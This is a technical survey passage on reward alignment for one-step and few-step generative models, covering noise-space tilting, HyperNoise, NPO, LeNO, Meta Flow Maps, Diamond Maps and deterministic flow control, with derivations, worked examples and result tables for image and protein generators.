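A one-step generator g turns a draw of noise z into a finished sample x = g(z) in a single network evaluation, so there is no intermediate sample to steer. If the network's weights stay fixed, the only way to change its outputs is to change the noise it receives.

### A single choice

As a decision process, generation now has one action, the choice of z, and the reward follows at once. Only one output can follow from z, so the average in the soft value disappears:

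V_0(z) = α log exp(r(g(z))/α) = r(g(z)).

For a one-step generator, the soft value, the expected reward and the highest reachable reward of a given initial noise are all the same number. The Bellman equation has no successive states to relate. A critic is unnecessary, because running the generator once and scoring the output gives the exact value.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, reach the same result from the continuous-time theory of Uehara and colleagues. When the path from noise to output is a single fixed jump, no drift remains to control. Only the second part of the problem that Tang split in two is left, the choice of a noise distribution q that maximises

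E_q[r(g(z))] − α KL(q‖p_0),

where p_0 is the standard Gaussian. ELEGANT had to train a network to predict V_0 before it could tilt the noise, whereas a one-step generator supplies V_0 directly.

The argument covers every deterministic sampler, including a four-step flow map, because the sample is a fixed function of the starting noise. *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan et al., 2025) extends it to stochastic samplers by collecting all the random draws into one vector z. For a diffusion model with T steps, z has T + 1 times as many dimensions as the data.

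### Tilting the noise

The solution is the tilted noise from continuous-time control, with r(g(z)) as V_0:

q*(z) = p_0(z) exp(r(g(z))/α)/Z.

If z comes from q*, the outputs g(z) follow the reward-tilted distribution p_r exactly. To prove this, take any bounded function f of the output:

E_{q*}[f(g(z))] = E_{p_0}[f(g(z)) exp(r(g(z))/α)]/Z = E_p[f(x) exp(r(x)/α)]/Z = E_{p_r}[f(x)].

The step from z to x works because g(z) is a draw from the base model p whenever z is Gaussian. The other steps use the definitions of q* and p_r, which share the same constant Z. Since f is arbitrary, the two output distributions are identical. Tilting the noise distribution also avoids the initial value function bias, which comes from leaving that distribution unchanged.

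The proof doesn't use the probability of an output, which is impractical to compute for most one-step networks. Venkatraman and colleagues stress that g need not be smooth or invertible, so it may map many values of z to the same output.

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, had already proved the identity for generative adversarial networks (GANs), one-step generators trained against a classifier that distinguishes real samples from generated ones. Their reward was the classifier's log-odds, a choice Beltran-Velez and colleagues later made too, for Adjoint Matching. They sampled the tilted noise by repeatedly moving z along the gradient of log q* and adding a little randomness each time. On a set of small images, this raised the Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety, from 8.22 to 9.09.

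Such a search has to start again for every image. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) introduces ZeNO, which needs no gradients but takes several reward evaluations per update. Other recent methods train a network once to produce good noise.

### The penalty in noise space and output space

Training on noise is useful only if the KL penalty on the noise has the right effect on the outputs. Write q_g for the distribution of g(z) when z comes from q. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

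KL(q‖p_0) = KL(q_g‖p) + E_{x∼q_g}[KL(q(z|x)‖p_0(z|x))].

The final term measures how much q changes the distribution of the noise z that leads to each output. It is never negative, so the penalty in noise space is at least as large as the penalty in output space. If g is invertible, only one z leads to each output, so the two penalties are equal.

They are also equal for q*, even if g is not invertible, because q* reweights p_0 by the same factor at every z that g maps to the same output. The two problems therefore have the same maximum value, α log Z. Eyring and colleagues prove that q* has the smallest KL divergence from p_0 of all noise distributions that produce the tilted output distribution.

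Suppose g produces image A when z is negative and image B when z is positive, and r(B) − r(A) = α log 3. Tilting multiplies the weight of B by 3 relative to A:

- B's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 3/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.75.
- The KL divergence is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131, in both spaces.
- The average reward is r(A) + 0.75 α log 3 = r(A) + 0.824α.
- Reward minus penalty is r(A) + 0.693α, or r(A) + α log 2, which is the soft value before the choice of z.

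A badly chosen q is penalized for changes that don't affect the outputs. If it still produced B half the time, but drew the noise for B from only half of the usual region, the distribution of outputs would be the same as before. The penalty would therefore be zero in output space, but 0.5 log 2 = 0.347 in noise space.

### Noise Hypernetworks

The method of Eyring and colleagues, HyperNoise, trains a network f to correct the noise, so that the generator receives z + f(z). The network f is a copy of the generator with a small number of trainable weights, and its output starts at zero. If the correction is smooth and invertible, the exact penalty is

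KL(q‖p_0) = E[½|f(z)|² + tr J − log|det(I + J)|],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant is expensive to compute, so HyperNoise keeps only the first term and minimises

E[½|f(z)|² − r(g(z + f(z)))/α].

Dropping the other terms introduces no error if f moves every z by the same amount. Otherwise, Eyring and colleagues bound the error by d(−log(1 − L) − L), where d is the number of noise dimensions and L < 1 limits how fast f can change with z. They call the error negligible for small L, but SANA-Sprint, one of the image generators they use, has 32,768 noise dimensions, so the bound is about 176 even at L = 0.1. Training starts with L = 0 and penalizes large corrections, but nothing enforces L < 1.

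The example with images A and B shows the effect of the missing terms. The simplified loss is lowest when every z between −1.48 and 0 moves to just above 0, which raises B's share to 93 per cent instead of 75. This puts 43 per cent of the noise at practically a single point, for which the exact penalty would be infinite. Gradient training wouldn't find this solution, however, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero. f would stay at zero and B's share at 50 per cent.

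For real images, the reward's gradient is informative. Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPS v2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore, and tested on GenEval, which they did not use in training. The comparison method in the table, ReNO, searches for the best noise separately for each image.

| Generator | Original GenEval score | HyperNoise | ReNO | Seconds per image, HyperNoise and ReNO |
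|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.3 and 20 |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.3 and 30 |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.9 and 40 |

HyperNoise achieved about half of ReNO's improvement with a small fraction of the computation. Its correction for SANA-Sprint was trained with one-step generation but also raised the four-step score from 0.73 to 0.77. Images for the same prompt became somewhat more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.780 to 0.825.

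Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint's own weights on the same rewards lowered its one-step score to 0.67 and introduced visible artefacts. But Eyring and colleagues consider a KL penalty intractable for that kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from freezing the generator and how much from the penalty.

### Noise Policy Optimization

HyperNoise requires the reward's gradient, and its single correction may be too simple to reproduce a complicated q*. A diffusion or flow model can instead build z in several steps. There are then intermediate states again, now inside the noise sampler, and each has a soft value. Venkatraman and colleagues train such a sampler with a GFlowNet-style loss over whole paths. Like path consistency learning, this loss compares rewards with log-probability ratios, but it requires only the value at the start.

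Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, also use a flow model to produce the noise, but they train it without its sampling paths. Each round of their method, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), has four steps:

1. Draw several z from the current noise model, run the frozen generator and score the outputs.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each score to get an advantage A.
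3. Mix each z with new Gaussian noise, as in flow matching.
4. Train the noise model's velocity towards the z with positive A and away from those with negative A, with a penalty for leaving a flow that maps the Gaussian to itself.

This requires neither a reward gradient nor a critic, but it relies on approximations. Shin and colleagues call their estimate of the ratio between new and old probabilities heuristic, and they replace the KL divergence with a squared difference in velocity whose weight they tune for each task. The trained noise model therefore isn't guaranteed to match q* for any particular α.

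The table compares NPO with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that changes the generator's weights. The image results are for four-step SANA-Sprint. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and very low values here come from text that keeps repeating itself. A protein structure is designable if some amino-acid sequence is predicted to fold into it.

| Task and measure | Frozen generator | Flow-GRPO | NPO |
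|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic images: reward | 6.18 | 6.67 | 6.54 |
| Aesthetic images: ImageReward | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Compressible images: reward | −0.515 | −0.111 | −0.185 |
| Compressible images: ImageReward | 0.98 | −2.00 | 0.32 |
| Text about science: reward | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Text about science: perplexity | 42.2 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Varied protein structures: reward | −0.86 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
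| Varied protein structures: designable share | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

NPO did much less damage than Flow-GRPO, but freezing the generator didn't prevent all of it. The compressible images lost half their diversity. The protein reward favours a mix of structural elements within each protein, yet the proteins became more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.57. Designability also varied widely between training runs.

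A Gaussian gives positive density to every z, including values so unlikely that the generator was hardly ever trained on them. A noise model that shifts towards such values can get poor outputs from an unchanged network. This may explain part of the damage.

Generation with NPO takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as with the frozen generator alone. On one-step SD-Turbo, NPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.46. Choosing the best of 32 images reached 6.57 but took about 17 times as long. On proteins, NPO's average reward was far above −0.29, the reward of the best of 256 ordinary samples. NPO must therefore have concentrated on noise that the Gaussian seldom produces.

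### LeNO

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, return to correcting a given z, but use only the reward's value. Their method, LeNO, predicts a correction m(z), adds Gaussian noise ε and rescales the result to the original length:

z′ = |z| (z + m(z) + σε)/|z + m(z) + σε|.

For images, training tries 32 draws of ε around the same z and shifts m(z) towards those with above-average rewards.

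Rescaling keeps z′ at a typical length for Gaussian noise. It also leads to a simple bound on the penalty. If m is zero, z′ is still exactly Gaussian, because its length hasn't changed and all directions remain equally likely. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that

KL(q‖p_0) ≤ E|m(z)|²/(2σ²).

Unlike HyperNoise's approximation, this bound doesn't require the correction to be invertible or to change slowly. But it can be very loose. In the example with images A and B, using σ = 0.2 as in LeNO's image experiments, the correction that maximises reward minus α times the bound raises B's share only to about 52.5 per cent. LeNO also can't reproduce a q* that favours longer or shorter noise vectors, because it never changes their length.

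In practice, Kim and colleagues rescale the rewards within each group and choose the penalty's weight by experiment. With ImageReward as the reward, the gain was 0.189 without a penalty, 0.250 with a weight of 0.01, and 0.011 with a weight of 1.

LeNO's correction contains a value gradient, even though LeNO has no critic. Kim and colleagues show that, for small corrections and before rescaling, the best correction m(z) is σ²/α times the gradient of the average reward around z. This is Kappen's push along the value gradient, applied to the noise. The gradient varies with z, and a version of LeNO that used the same correction for every z soon stopped improving.

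On SDXL-Turbo, Kim and colleagues trained LeNO and HyperNoise separately for each of three rewards.

| Method | Generator evaluations per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best of 800 images | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| LeNO, best of 50 images | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

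HyperNoise was marginally ahead on GenEval, where it raised SANA-Sprint's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and LeNO raised it to 0.70.

A learned correction saves the most computation when each reward evaluation requires a lot of it. Kim and colleagues used protein designability as a reward, which is computed by designing several sequences for each structure and predicting how they fold. LeNO raised the share of designable structures from 0.15 to 0.31 for a smaller one-step generator and from 0.29 to 0.42 for a larger one. ZeNO reached 0.28 and 0.40 with 480 reward evaluations per structure. LeNO's training used about 36,000 evaluations, as many as ZeNO uses for 75 structures.

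### Outputs the generator cannot produce

A frozen generator can't produce anything outside its range, whatever noise it is given. Che and colleagues note that if a GAN misses part of the data, tilting its noise distribution can't recover that part. As a partial remedy, they add a little noise to the GAN's outputs, but this reaches only samples close to those the GAN already produces.

Shin and colleagues reply that every method aiming at the reward-tilted distribution has this limit. Changing the generator's weights can create new outputs only by departing from that distribution. A penalty for moving samples, such as the one Mammadov and colleagues use, does allow new outputs.

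Even outputs within the range are hard to reach if they are rare. If image B had a base probability of one in a million, a reward advantage of α log 3 would raise it to only about three in a million. B would need an advantage of about 13.8α to make up half the samples. A method that learns only from the rewards of its own samples would also need about a million draws, on average, to produce B once.

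## 2026: flow maps used to compute the soft value

A half-finished sample, unlike the starting noise of a one-step generator, can become many outputs under the memoryless SDE, and its soft value depends on all of them. Two methods from early 2026, Meta Flow Maps and Diamond Maps, train a network to sample from the posterior over these outputs, so each network evaluation produces one possible output.

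An ordinary flow map can't do this, because it returns the same endpoint however often we run it. In the two-point example with rewards of 0 and 1, it sends x = 0.1 at t = 0.5 to +1, which suggests a value of 1 instead of the soft value of 0.71 (at α = 1). Potaptchik and colleagues point out that flow-map training only requires the map to carry the overall distribution at one time to the overall distribution at another. It doesn't require the right spread of endpoints for each x, and no deterministic function of x could provide one. (The reward of the flow map's single endpoint is the value function of a deterministic sampler, which the next section covers.)

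### The Bellman equation in consistency training

*Stable Consistency Tuning* (Wang, Geng and Li, 2024) shows that the training of consistency models follows a Bellman equation, so these models might seem to contain a value function already. Training moves a model's predicted endpoint f(x_t) towards its own prediction at a slightly later point x_{t′} on the same ODE path. Critics in reinforcement learning use the same bootstrapping, called temporal-difference learning.

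To get the equation, write the prediction as f(x_t) = x_t/t − h(x_t), where h is the correction that turns the rescaled noisy sample into the clean one. The two predictions agree when

h(x_t) = c + h(x_{t′}), with c = x_t/t − x_{t′}/t′.

A distilled sampler is not a value function for the reward, although c corresponds to the one-step reward here and h to the value. The term c is an integral of the diffusion model's noise predictions between t and t′, and does not depend on anyone's preferences. At x = 0.1 and t = 0.5 in the two-point example, h is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, whether the reward favours +1 or −1. For an image, h is a vector with as many components as the image, not a single number.

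The analogy helps explain how consistency models train. Distillation computes c with a pretrained diffusion model, which makes training stable but limits the result to what that model has learned. Training directly on data estimates c from a single example, which is correct on average but noisy. Shorter time steps reduce the error in c, but information from the finished sample must then pass through more updates, as with a bootstrapped critic. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over several examples that could have produced the same noisy image. With this and other changes, their model reached an FID of 2.42 in one step and 1.55 in two on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

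### GLASS Flows

One way to sample from the posterior is to run the memoryless SDE from x_t to the end many times, but each sample requires a full simulation. *GLASS Flows* (2025) replaces the SDE with an ODE and requires no new training. The ODE has its own time variable s. It starts from pure noise at s = 0 and, with x_t held fixed, ends at s = 1 with a finished sample compatible with x_t.

Partway along, there are two noisy versions of the same unknown endpoint, x_t and the inner state x̄_s. If the noise is Gaussian, a weighted average of the two contains everything they reveal about the endpoint. After rescaling, it is equivalent to a single noisy version at a later time t*, where

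(t*/(1 − t*))² = (t/(1 − t))² + (s/(1 − s))².

For example, two versions at time 0.5 are together as informative as one at t* = 0.59. The pretrained network can predict the average endpoint m from this combined state. The inner state then moves with velocity (m − x̄_s)/(1 − s), which has the same form as in ordinary flow matching.

The draws are exact if the network is exact and the steps are small enough. But each draw requires several network evaluations of its own, and steering a sample requires new draws at every step.

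### Meta Flow Maps

Potaptchik and colleagues compress these inner paths in the same way that a flow map compresses ordinary ones. A Meta Flow Map X_{s,u}(x̄; t, x) jumps from inner time s to inner time u and takes the noisy sample x and its time t as extra inputs. For new Gaussian noise ε,

x̂_1 = X_{0,1}(ε; t, x)

is a draw from the posterior in one evaluation. In the two-point example at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the exact map returns +1 when ε is above −0.25 and −1 otherwise, which gives the correct 60–40 split. At t = 0, x contains no information about the endpoint, so the map becomes an ordinary generator.

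Training needs no posterior samples:

1. Take a training example x_1 and mix it with noise to make x_t.
2. Mix the same example with separate noise x̄_0 to make the inner state x̄_s.
3. Train the network's instantaneous velocity at x̄_s, given x_t, to predict x_1 − x̄_0.
4. Add a consistency loss so that the longer jumps agree with this velocity.

This works because, among training pairs that share the same x_t, the examples x_1 follow the posterior exactly. If a pretrained flow model is available, its GLASS velocity can replace the target in the third step, which removes the target's randomness.

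The soft value at each x depends only on the distribution of endpoints, so the map only has to get that distribution right. Mirafzali and Marinescu contrast this weaker requirement with "strong" stochastic flow maps, which reproduce the SDE's endpoint for each noise path.

For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, Potaptchik and colleagues added about 8 million parameters to a deterministic flow map with 675 million. The new model had an FID of 3.72 with one evaluation and 1.97 with four, compared with 2.16 and 1.51 for the original. Adding the ability to draw from the posterior therefore reduced image quality somewhat.

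### Two estimates of the value gradient

The gradient-free estimator draws N endpoints and averages them with weights w_i proportional to exp(r(x̂_1^i)/α):

∇V_t(x) ≈ (αt/(1 − t)²) (Σ_i w_i x̂_1^i − m_t(x)).

Here m_t(x) is the base model's average endpoint, which can be computed from its velocity. The formula uses the difference between the average endpoints before and after tilting. In the two-point example with α = 1, tilting moves the average from 0.197 to 0.604, and the factor in front is 2, so the value gradient is 0.81.

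The gradient-based estimator instead keeps each ε fixed and measures how the reward of its endpoint changes as x moves:

∇V_t(x) ≈ Σ_i w_i ∇_x r(X_{0,1}(ε_i; t, x)).

This requires a differentiable reward and a map that changes smoothly with x. The exact map in the two-point example doesn't change smoothly. A small change in x leaves almost every draw at the same endpoint and only alters how many end at +1, so the gradient estimate is zero when the true gradient is 0.81. Natural images vary more continuously, but a similar problem could arise when a small change in x switches the endpoint from one kind of object to another.

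The gradient-free estimator is noisier. Suppose every image has the same reward, so the true value gradient is zero. The gradient-based estimate is then exactly zero. The gradient-free estimate is the difference between the average of N random images and the true average, multiplied by a factor that grows as t approaches 1. With thousands of dimensions, this noise can be very large.

The experiments fit this account. Potaptchik and colleagues first steered a model of three Gaussian clusters in the plane towards a distribution they could compute exactly. With 128 draws per step, the gradient-free estimator reduced the distance to the target from 2.49 to 0.29, and the gradient-based one reduced it to 0.51. On handwritten digits, the target was a mixture of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the ratio 1:1:2:2:4. Scoring the average endpoint produced too many 9s. Both estimators approached the correct ratio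 as the number of draws increased, but the gradient-based one came much closer, and it also did far better on ImageNet.

### The bias from a finite number of draws

Both estimators are consistent, meaning that they converge to the right answer as the number of draws grows. With finitely many draws, they are biased. The cause is easiest to see in the estimate of the value itself,

V̂ = α log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x̂_1^i)/α)].

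The earlier state that leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance has a soft value of 1.43 at α = 1. With one draw, V̂ is the reward of that draw, which averages 1. With two draws, V̂ is 0 a quarter of the time, 1.43 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.43 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.22.

| Draws | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.34 |
| 32 | 1.42 |
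| Exact soft value | 1.43 |

The average of exp(r/α) over N samples is unbiased for any N, but its log is biased low because the average is noisy. This follows from Jensen's inequality. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove that the expected reward is never above the soft value.

For large N, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but small batches can still miss rare high-reward endpoints, as in the two-step sampler. If 1 per cent of endpoints have a reward of 2, the rest have a reward of 0, and α = 0.1, the soft value is 1.54, but 72 per cent of batches of 32 draws give an estimate of zero.

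The gradient estimates are also biased, because each is a ratio of two sample averages. With a single draw, the gradient-based estimator averages to the gradient of the expected reward. The gradient-free estimator averages to zero and so gives no systematic steering, because the single draw has weight 1 and its mean is m_t(x). With two draws, the gradient-free estimator averages 0.44 in the two-point example, a little over half the true gradient.

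Potaptchik and colleagues prove that a sampler steered by the gradient-based estimator, with K steps and N draws at each, has a KL divergence from the tilted distribution of at most C(1/K + 1/N). In Wasserstein distance, the bound is C(1/√K + 1/N). The second bound falls faster with N than the usual 1/√N for averages of random draws, because new draws at each step let much of the noise cancel and leave mainly the bias. The constant C grows exponentially with the dimension, so for images the theorem shows how fast the error falls but gives no useful estimate of its size. The proof also assumes an exact map, a bounded reward and a noise level that is neither zero nor infinite, though the memoryless schedule violates the noise condition at both ends.

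### Steering on ImageNet

To test the value estimates directly, Potaptchik and colleagues added noise to photographs of tabby cats and estimated each noisy image's value under ImageReward. The reference estimate used 200 runs of a 200-step SDE. For the same number of draws, the Meta Flow Map's estimates correlated better with this reference than GLASS Flows' estimates did at every noise level and computing budget tested. The advantage was largest with one evaluation per draw.

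They then steered generation towards "a high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat", as scored by ImageReward, PickScore or HPS v2. They compared this with Best-of-1000, which generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Each result was an average over 128 images. With a single draw per step, gradient-based steering achieved a higher reward than Best-of-1000 on all three reward models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Images steered with HPS v2 also beat Best-of-1000 on PickScore, and vice versa, which makes it less likely that steering only exploited flaws in one reward model.

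How much steering reduces compute relative to Best-of-1000 depends on the number of sampling steps, which was 250 for both methods. By the paper's count, which includes reward evaluations and backward passes, steering used 1,250 evaluations and Best-of-1000 used 251,000. But the Meta Flow Map can also generate good images in four steps. Best-of-1000 would then need about 5,000 evaluations, only four times as many as steering used.

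The experiment also doesn't test whether the outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution. The steering term was often much larger than the base velocity, so the researchers rescaled it to the same length at every step. With one draw, this removes α from the method, and the direction follows the expected reward. The result does show that one draw from the posterior can provide a useful direction. Scoring the average endpoint, which also takes one evaluation per step, gave clearly lower rewards for the same computation.

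The flow map needs only one evaluation, but the steered sampler still needs many small steps because it adds the value gradient to the velocity.

### Fine-tuning with posterior draws

Fine-tuning can store the value gradient in a model's weights, so that sampling no longer requires posterior draws. Training a network on the estimates above would also store their bias. Potaptchik and colleagues avoid this by removing the division that causes it. The optimal velocity b*_t satisfies

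E[exp(r(x̂_1)/α) (b*_t(x) − b_t(x)) − ((1 − t)/t) ∇_x exp(r(x̂_1)/α)] = 0,

where the average is over ε. This condition contains only plain averages, which even a single draw estimates without bias, and their loss has b*_t as its only fixed point. The states x can come from mixing data with noise, so training never has to generate samples with the current model. With a small α, however, the exponentials can make these estimates very noisy.

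They fine-tuned the ImageNet model on all classes, using HPS v2 multiplied by 10, 25 or 50 as the reward. Scores on HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore all rose steadily during training.

The fine-tuned network is an instantaneous velocity field, and its published samples took 250 ODE steps. For each new reward, few-step generation therefore requires fine-tuning followed by another round of distillation, into either a flow map or a new Meta Flow Map for the tilted distribution. Potaptchik and colleagues describe both options but report fine-tuning results only for the velocity field.

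### Diamond Maps

*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) developed the same kind of posterior sampler at the same time. Its Posterior Diamond Map is distilled from GLASS Flows. The table compares the two on ImageNet. The researchers added noise to real images, drew one endpoint for each noisy image and computed the FID of the endpoints.

| Time of the noisy image | GLASS, 1 step | Diamond, 1 step | GLASS, 8 steps | Diamond, 8 steps |
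|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 213.6 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| t = 0.3 | 79.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| t = 0.5 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Distillation made one-step draws usable. However, FID is a weak test of posterior sampling, because a map would also score well if it generated realistic images unrelated to the noisy one. The correlation test for Meta Flow Maps is closer to what value estimation requires.

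A Posterior Diamond Map can also take a single stochastic step from t to a later time t′. The sampler stops the inner path early, at the point s where combining x̄_s with x_t gives a state with the noise level of t′. For a step from 0.5 to 0.6, this happens at s = 0.53. Holderrieth and colleagues prove that the new state has exactly the distribution that the memoryless SDE would give. *Flow-Map GRPO* showed that an ordinary flow map with added Gaussian noise can't match this distribution in general. But the Diamond Map step has no simple probability density, so a policy gradient like DDPO's can't use it directly.

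Stopping early also accumulates less error than jumping to a finished sample and adding noise again. After 20 steps on a set of celebrity faces, the FID was 8.4 with early stopping and 17.1 with the alternative.

Using several draws helps only when there is enough computation. Holderrieth and colleagues reconstructed 64 ImageNet images from versions reduced 32-fold in size and measured the perceptual distance from the originals. With 12 evaluations, guidance from an ordinary flow map's single endpoint gave a distance of 0.716, better than the Diamond Map's 0.773. With about 1,000 evaluations, the Diamond Map did better, at 0.606 against 0.638. Restricting it to one draw per step gave 0.617, so most of this improvement came from drawing an endpoint at random and the rest from averaging over several.

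### Reusing an ordinary flow map

The second design, Weighted Diamond Maps, needs no new training. It adds noise to x_t to get a state at an earlier time, then uses an ordinary flow map to jump from that state to the end. Different noise leads to different endpoints, but their distribution does not match the posterior. In the two-point example, going back from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 and jumping from there gives +1 about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under the posterior.

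Weighting the endpoints can correct the difference. An endpoint gets more weight if x_t is a plausible noisy version of it, and other terms in the weight account for how likely the added noise was to produce the earlier state. Holderrieth and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate of the value gradient is consistent.

For the version tested on large models, the researchers based the weights on the reward alone, because some of the correction terms grow with the number of dimensions and overwhelm the reward. They also rescaled the three parts of the gradient to equal length and chose the overall strength by hand. With these changes, the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate converges to the soft value's gradient.

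The tested version still worked well. The reward combined four models of human preference and prompt agreement. The table shows GenEval scores, which were not part of the reward. All the guidance methods return the highest-reward image found during the run.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Seconds | FLUX flow map | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 11 |
| Guidance from a single endpoint | – | – | 0.74 | 46 |
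| Best of many images | 0.79 | 15 | 0.75 | 703 |
| Weighted Diamond Maps | 0.83 | 10 | 0.79 | 483 |

On the FLUX flow map, a single endpoint per step gave about three quarters of the improvement in a tenth of the time. Scores kept rising as the number of draws increased to 64, whereas adding steps to single-endpoint guidance eventually made it worse. On SANA-Sprint, extra draws helped less, and Holderrieth and colleagues chose four.

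## 2025–2026: value functions for deterministic flows

A KL penalty requires a random sampler, so the soft value of a half-finished sample depends on many possible outputs. Along a deterministic flow, each state leads to only one output. Several methods published since December 2025 therefore replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the energy used to change the flow. A flow map can then estimate a state's value in one or two jumps, but the optimal sampler no longer produces the reward-tilted distribution.

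### Control energy in place of the KL penalty

Suppose the sampler follows dx_t/dt = b_t(x_t) + u_t(x_t), where b_t is the base model's velocity and u_t is the change that fine-tuning makes. The new objective is to maximise

E[ r(x_1) − (α/2) ∫ |u_t(x_t)|² dt ],

where the average is over the starting noise. Kappen's objective divides the energy by the noise variance σ², which would make any change to an ODE infinitely expensive. The new objective leaves out that division.

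The value of a state is now the final reward minus the control energy still to be spent, under the best possible control:

V_t(x) = max_u { r(x_1) − (α/2) ∫_t^1 |u_s(x_s)|² ds }, starting from x_t = x.

It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation without the noise term,

−∂V/∂t = b_t·∇V + |∇V|²/(2α), with V_1 = r,

and the optimal change in velocity is u*_t = ∇V_t/α.

Kappen's logarithmic substitution doesn't make this equation linear, because there is no noise term to cancel |∇V|². Without noise, the soft value is r(X_{t,1}(x)), the reward that the unchanged flow would reach, which excludes any gain from control. Mammadov and colleagues still obtain the deterministic problem from the stochastic one by letting the noise variance go to zero while weakening the KL penalty in proportion.

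A Gaussian example shows that the target has changed. Let the starting noise be a standard Gaussian, let the base drift be zero, so that every starting point is its own output, and let r(x)/α = −x²/2. Tilting multiplies the density exp(−x²/2) by another factor exp(−x²/2), which gives a variance of 1/2. In the deterministic problem, moving from x to y costs least at constant speed, so each sample maximises

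−y²/2 − (y − x)²/2.

The best endpoint is y = x/2. Every sample moves halfway to zero, and the variance is 1/4.

### Learning the value gradient

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* trains a network g to predict ∇V_t without first learning V_t. Differentiating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives a condition on the gradient alone:

∂g/∂t + (∇g)ᵀ(b_t + g/α) + (∇b_t)ᵀg = 0, with g = ∇r at t = 1.

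VGG-Flow generates paths with the current ODE and reduces the squared violation of both parts of this condition. It also trains the velocity to match b_t + g/α. It uses finite differences for the derivatives that require the most computation, which introduces some bias.

On Stable Diffusion 3, VGG-Flow raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.24 in 400 updates, while diversity fell only slightly, from 23.1 to 22.1. ReFL, which backpropagates the reward without a KL penalty, reached 10.00, but its diversity fell to 5.6. Lee, Chang and colleagues found that the learned part of g contributes almost nothing, so these results are weak evidence for the learned value gradient.

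The paper also proves that the control energy limits how far the output distribution moves. If the base velocity changes by at most L per unit of distance, the squared Wasserstein distance between the fine-tuned and base outputs is at most e^(2L+1) times the average of ∫|u_t|² dt. The energy does not bound the KL divergence, which also depends on how much the control locally compresses or spreads the samples. Even a low-energy control can compress samples enough to change their density greatly.

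### Deterministic adjoint matching

The first two terms of VGG-Flow's condition are the rate of change of g along an optimally controlled path. The condition therefore reduces to

dg_t/dt = −(∇b_t)ᵀg_t,

which is the lean adjoint equation of stochastic Adjoint Matching. There, the lean adjoint equals the value gradient only on average at the optimum. In a smooth deterministic problem, it equals the value gradient on every optimal path. Guo and colleagues therefore run Adjoint Matching on the ODE itself, training the change in velocity to match g_t/α.

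They also allow other penalties, such as (α/p)|u|^p. The optimal control then still points along the value gradient g, but its size is (|g|/α)^(1/(p−1)), so a higher p spreads the control more evenly over time. If the gradient grows eightfold during sampling, the control also grows eightfold under the quadratic penalty (p = 2), but only doubles with p = 4.

Backpropagating through every sampling step is slow, so Guo and colleagues also tried training only the last few. The table shows results for FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter text-to-image model, with 20 sampling steps and HPS v2 as the reward. Coverage measures how much of the base model's distribution the fine-tuned model still reaches.

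| Method | HPS v2 | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 | 25 |
| All 20 steps, p = 2 | 0.382 | 0.262 | 345 |
| Last step only, p = 2 | 0.413 | 0.376 | 32 |
| Last step only, p = 6 | 0.470 | 0.139 | 32 |

Training only the last step with the quadratic penalty improved reward and coverage, and took less than a tenth of the time. But the control then can't affect the early steps, which often determine what an image contains. The sixth-power penalty raised the reward further but lost much of the coverage.

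### Steering with a flow map

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, use the same control problem to steer a model without training it. The optimal control is the gradient of r(x_1) with respect to the current state, divided by α, where x_1 is the endpoint of the optimally controlled flow. This is circular, because finding the endpoint requires the control. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), uses the endpoint of the unchanged flow instead:

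u_t(x) = ∇_x r(X_{t,1}(x))/α.

Huang and colleagues justify this in two ways. For large α, the error in the control shrinks in proportion to 1/α². For any α, the formula gives the best push for a sampler that can steer only during a very short interval around t. FMRG is greedy in the sense that it chooses each push as if no others would follow.

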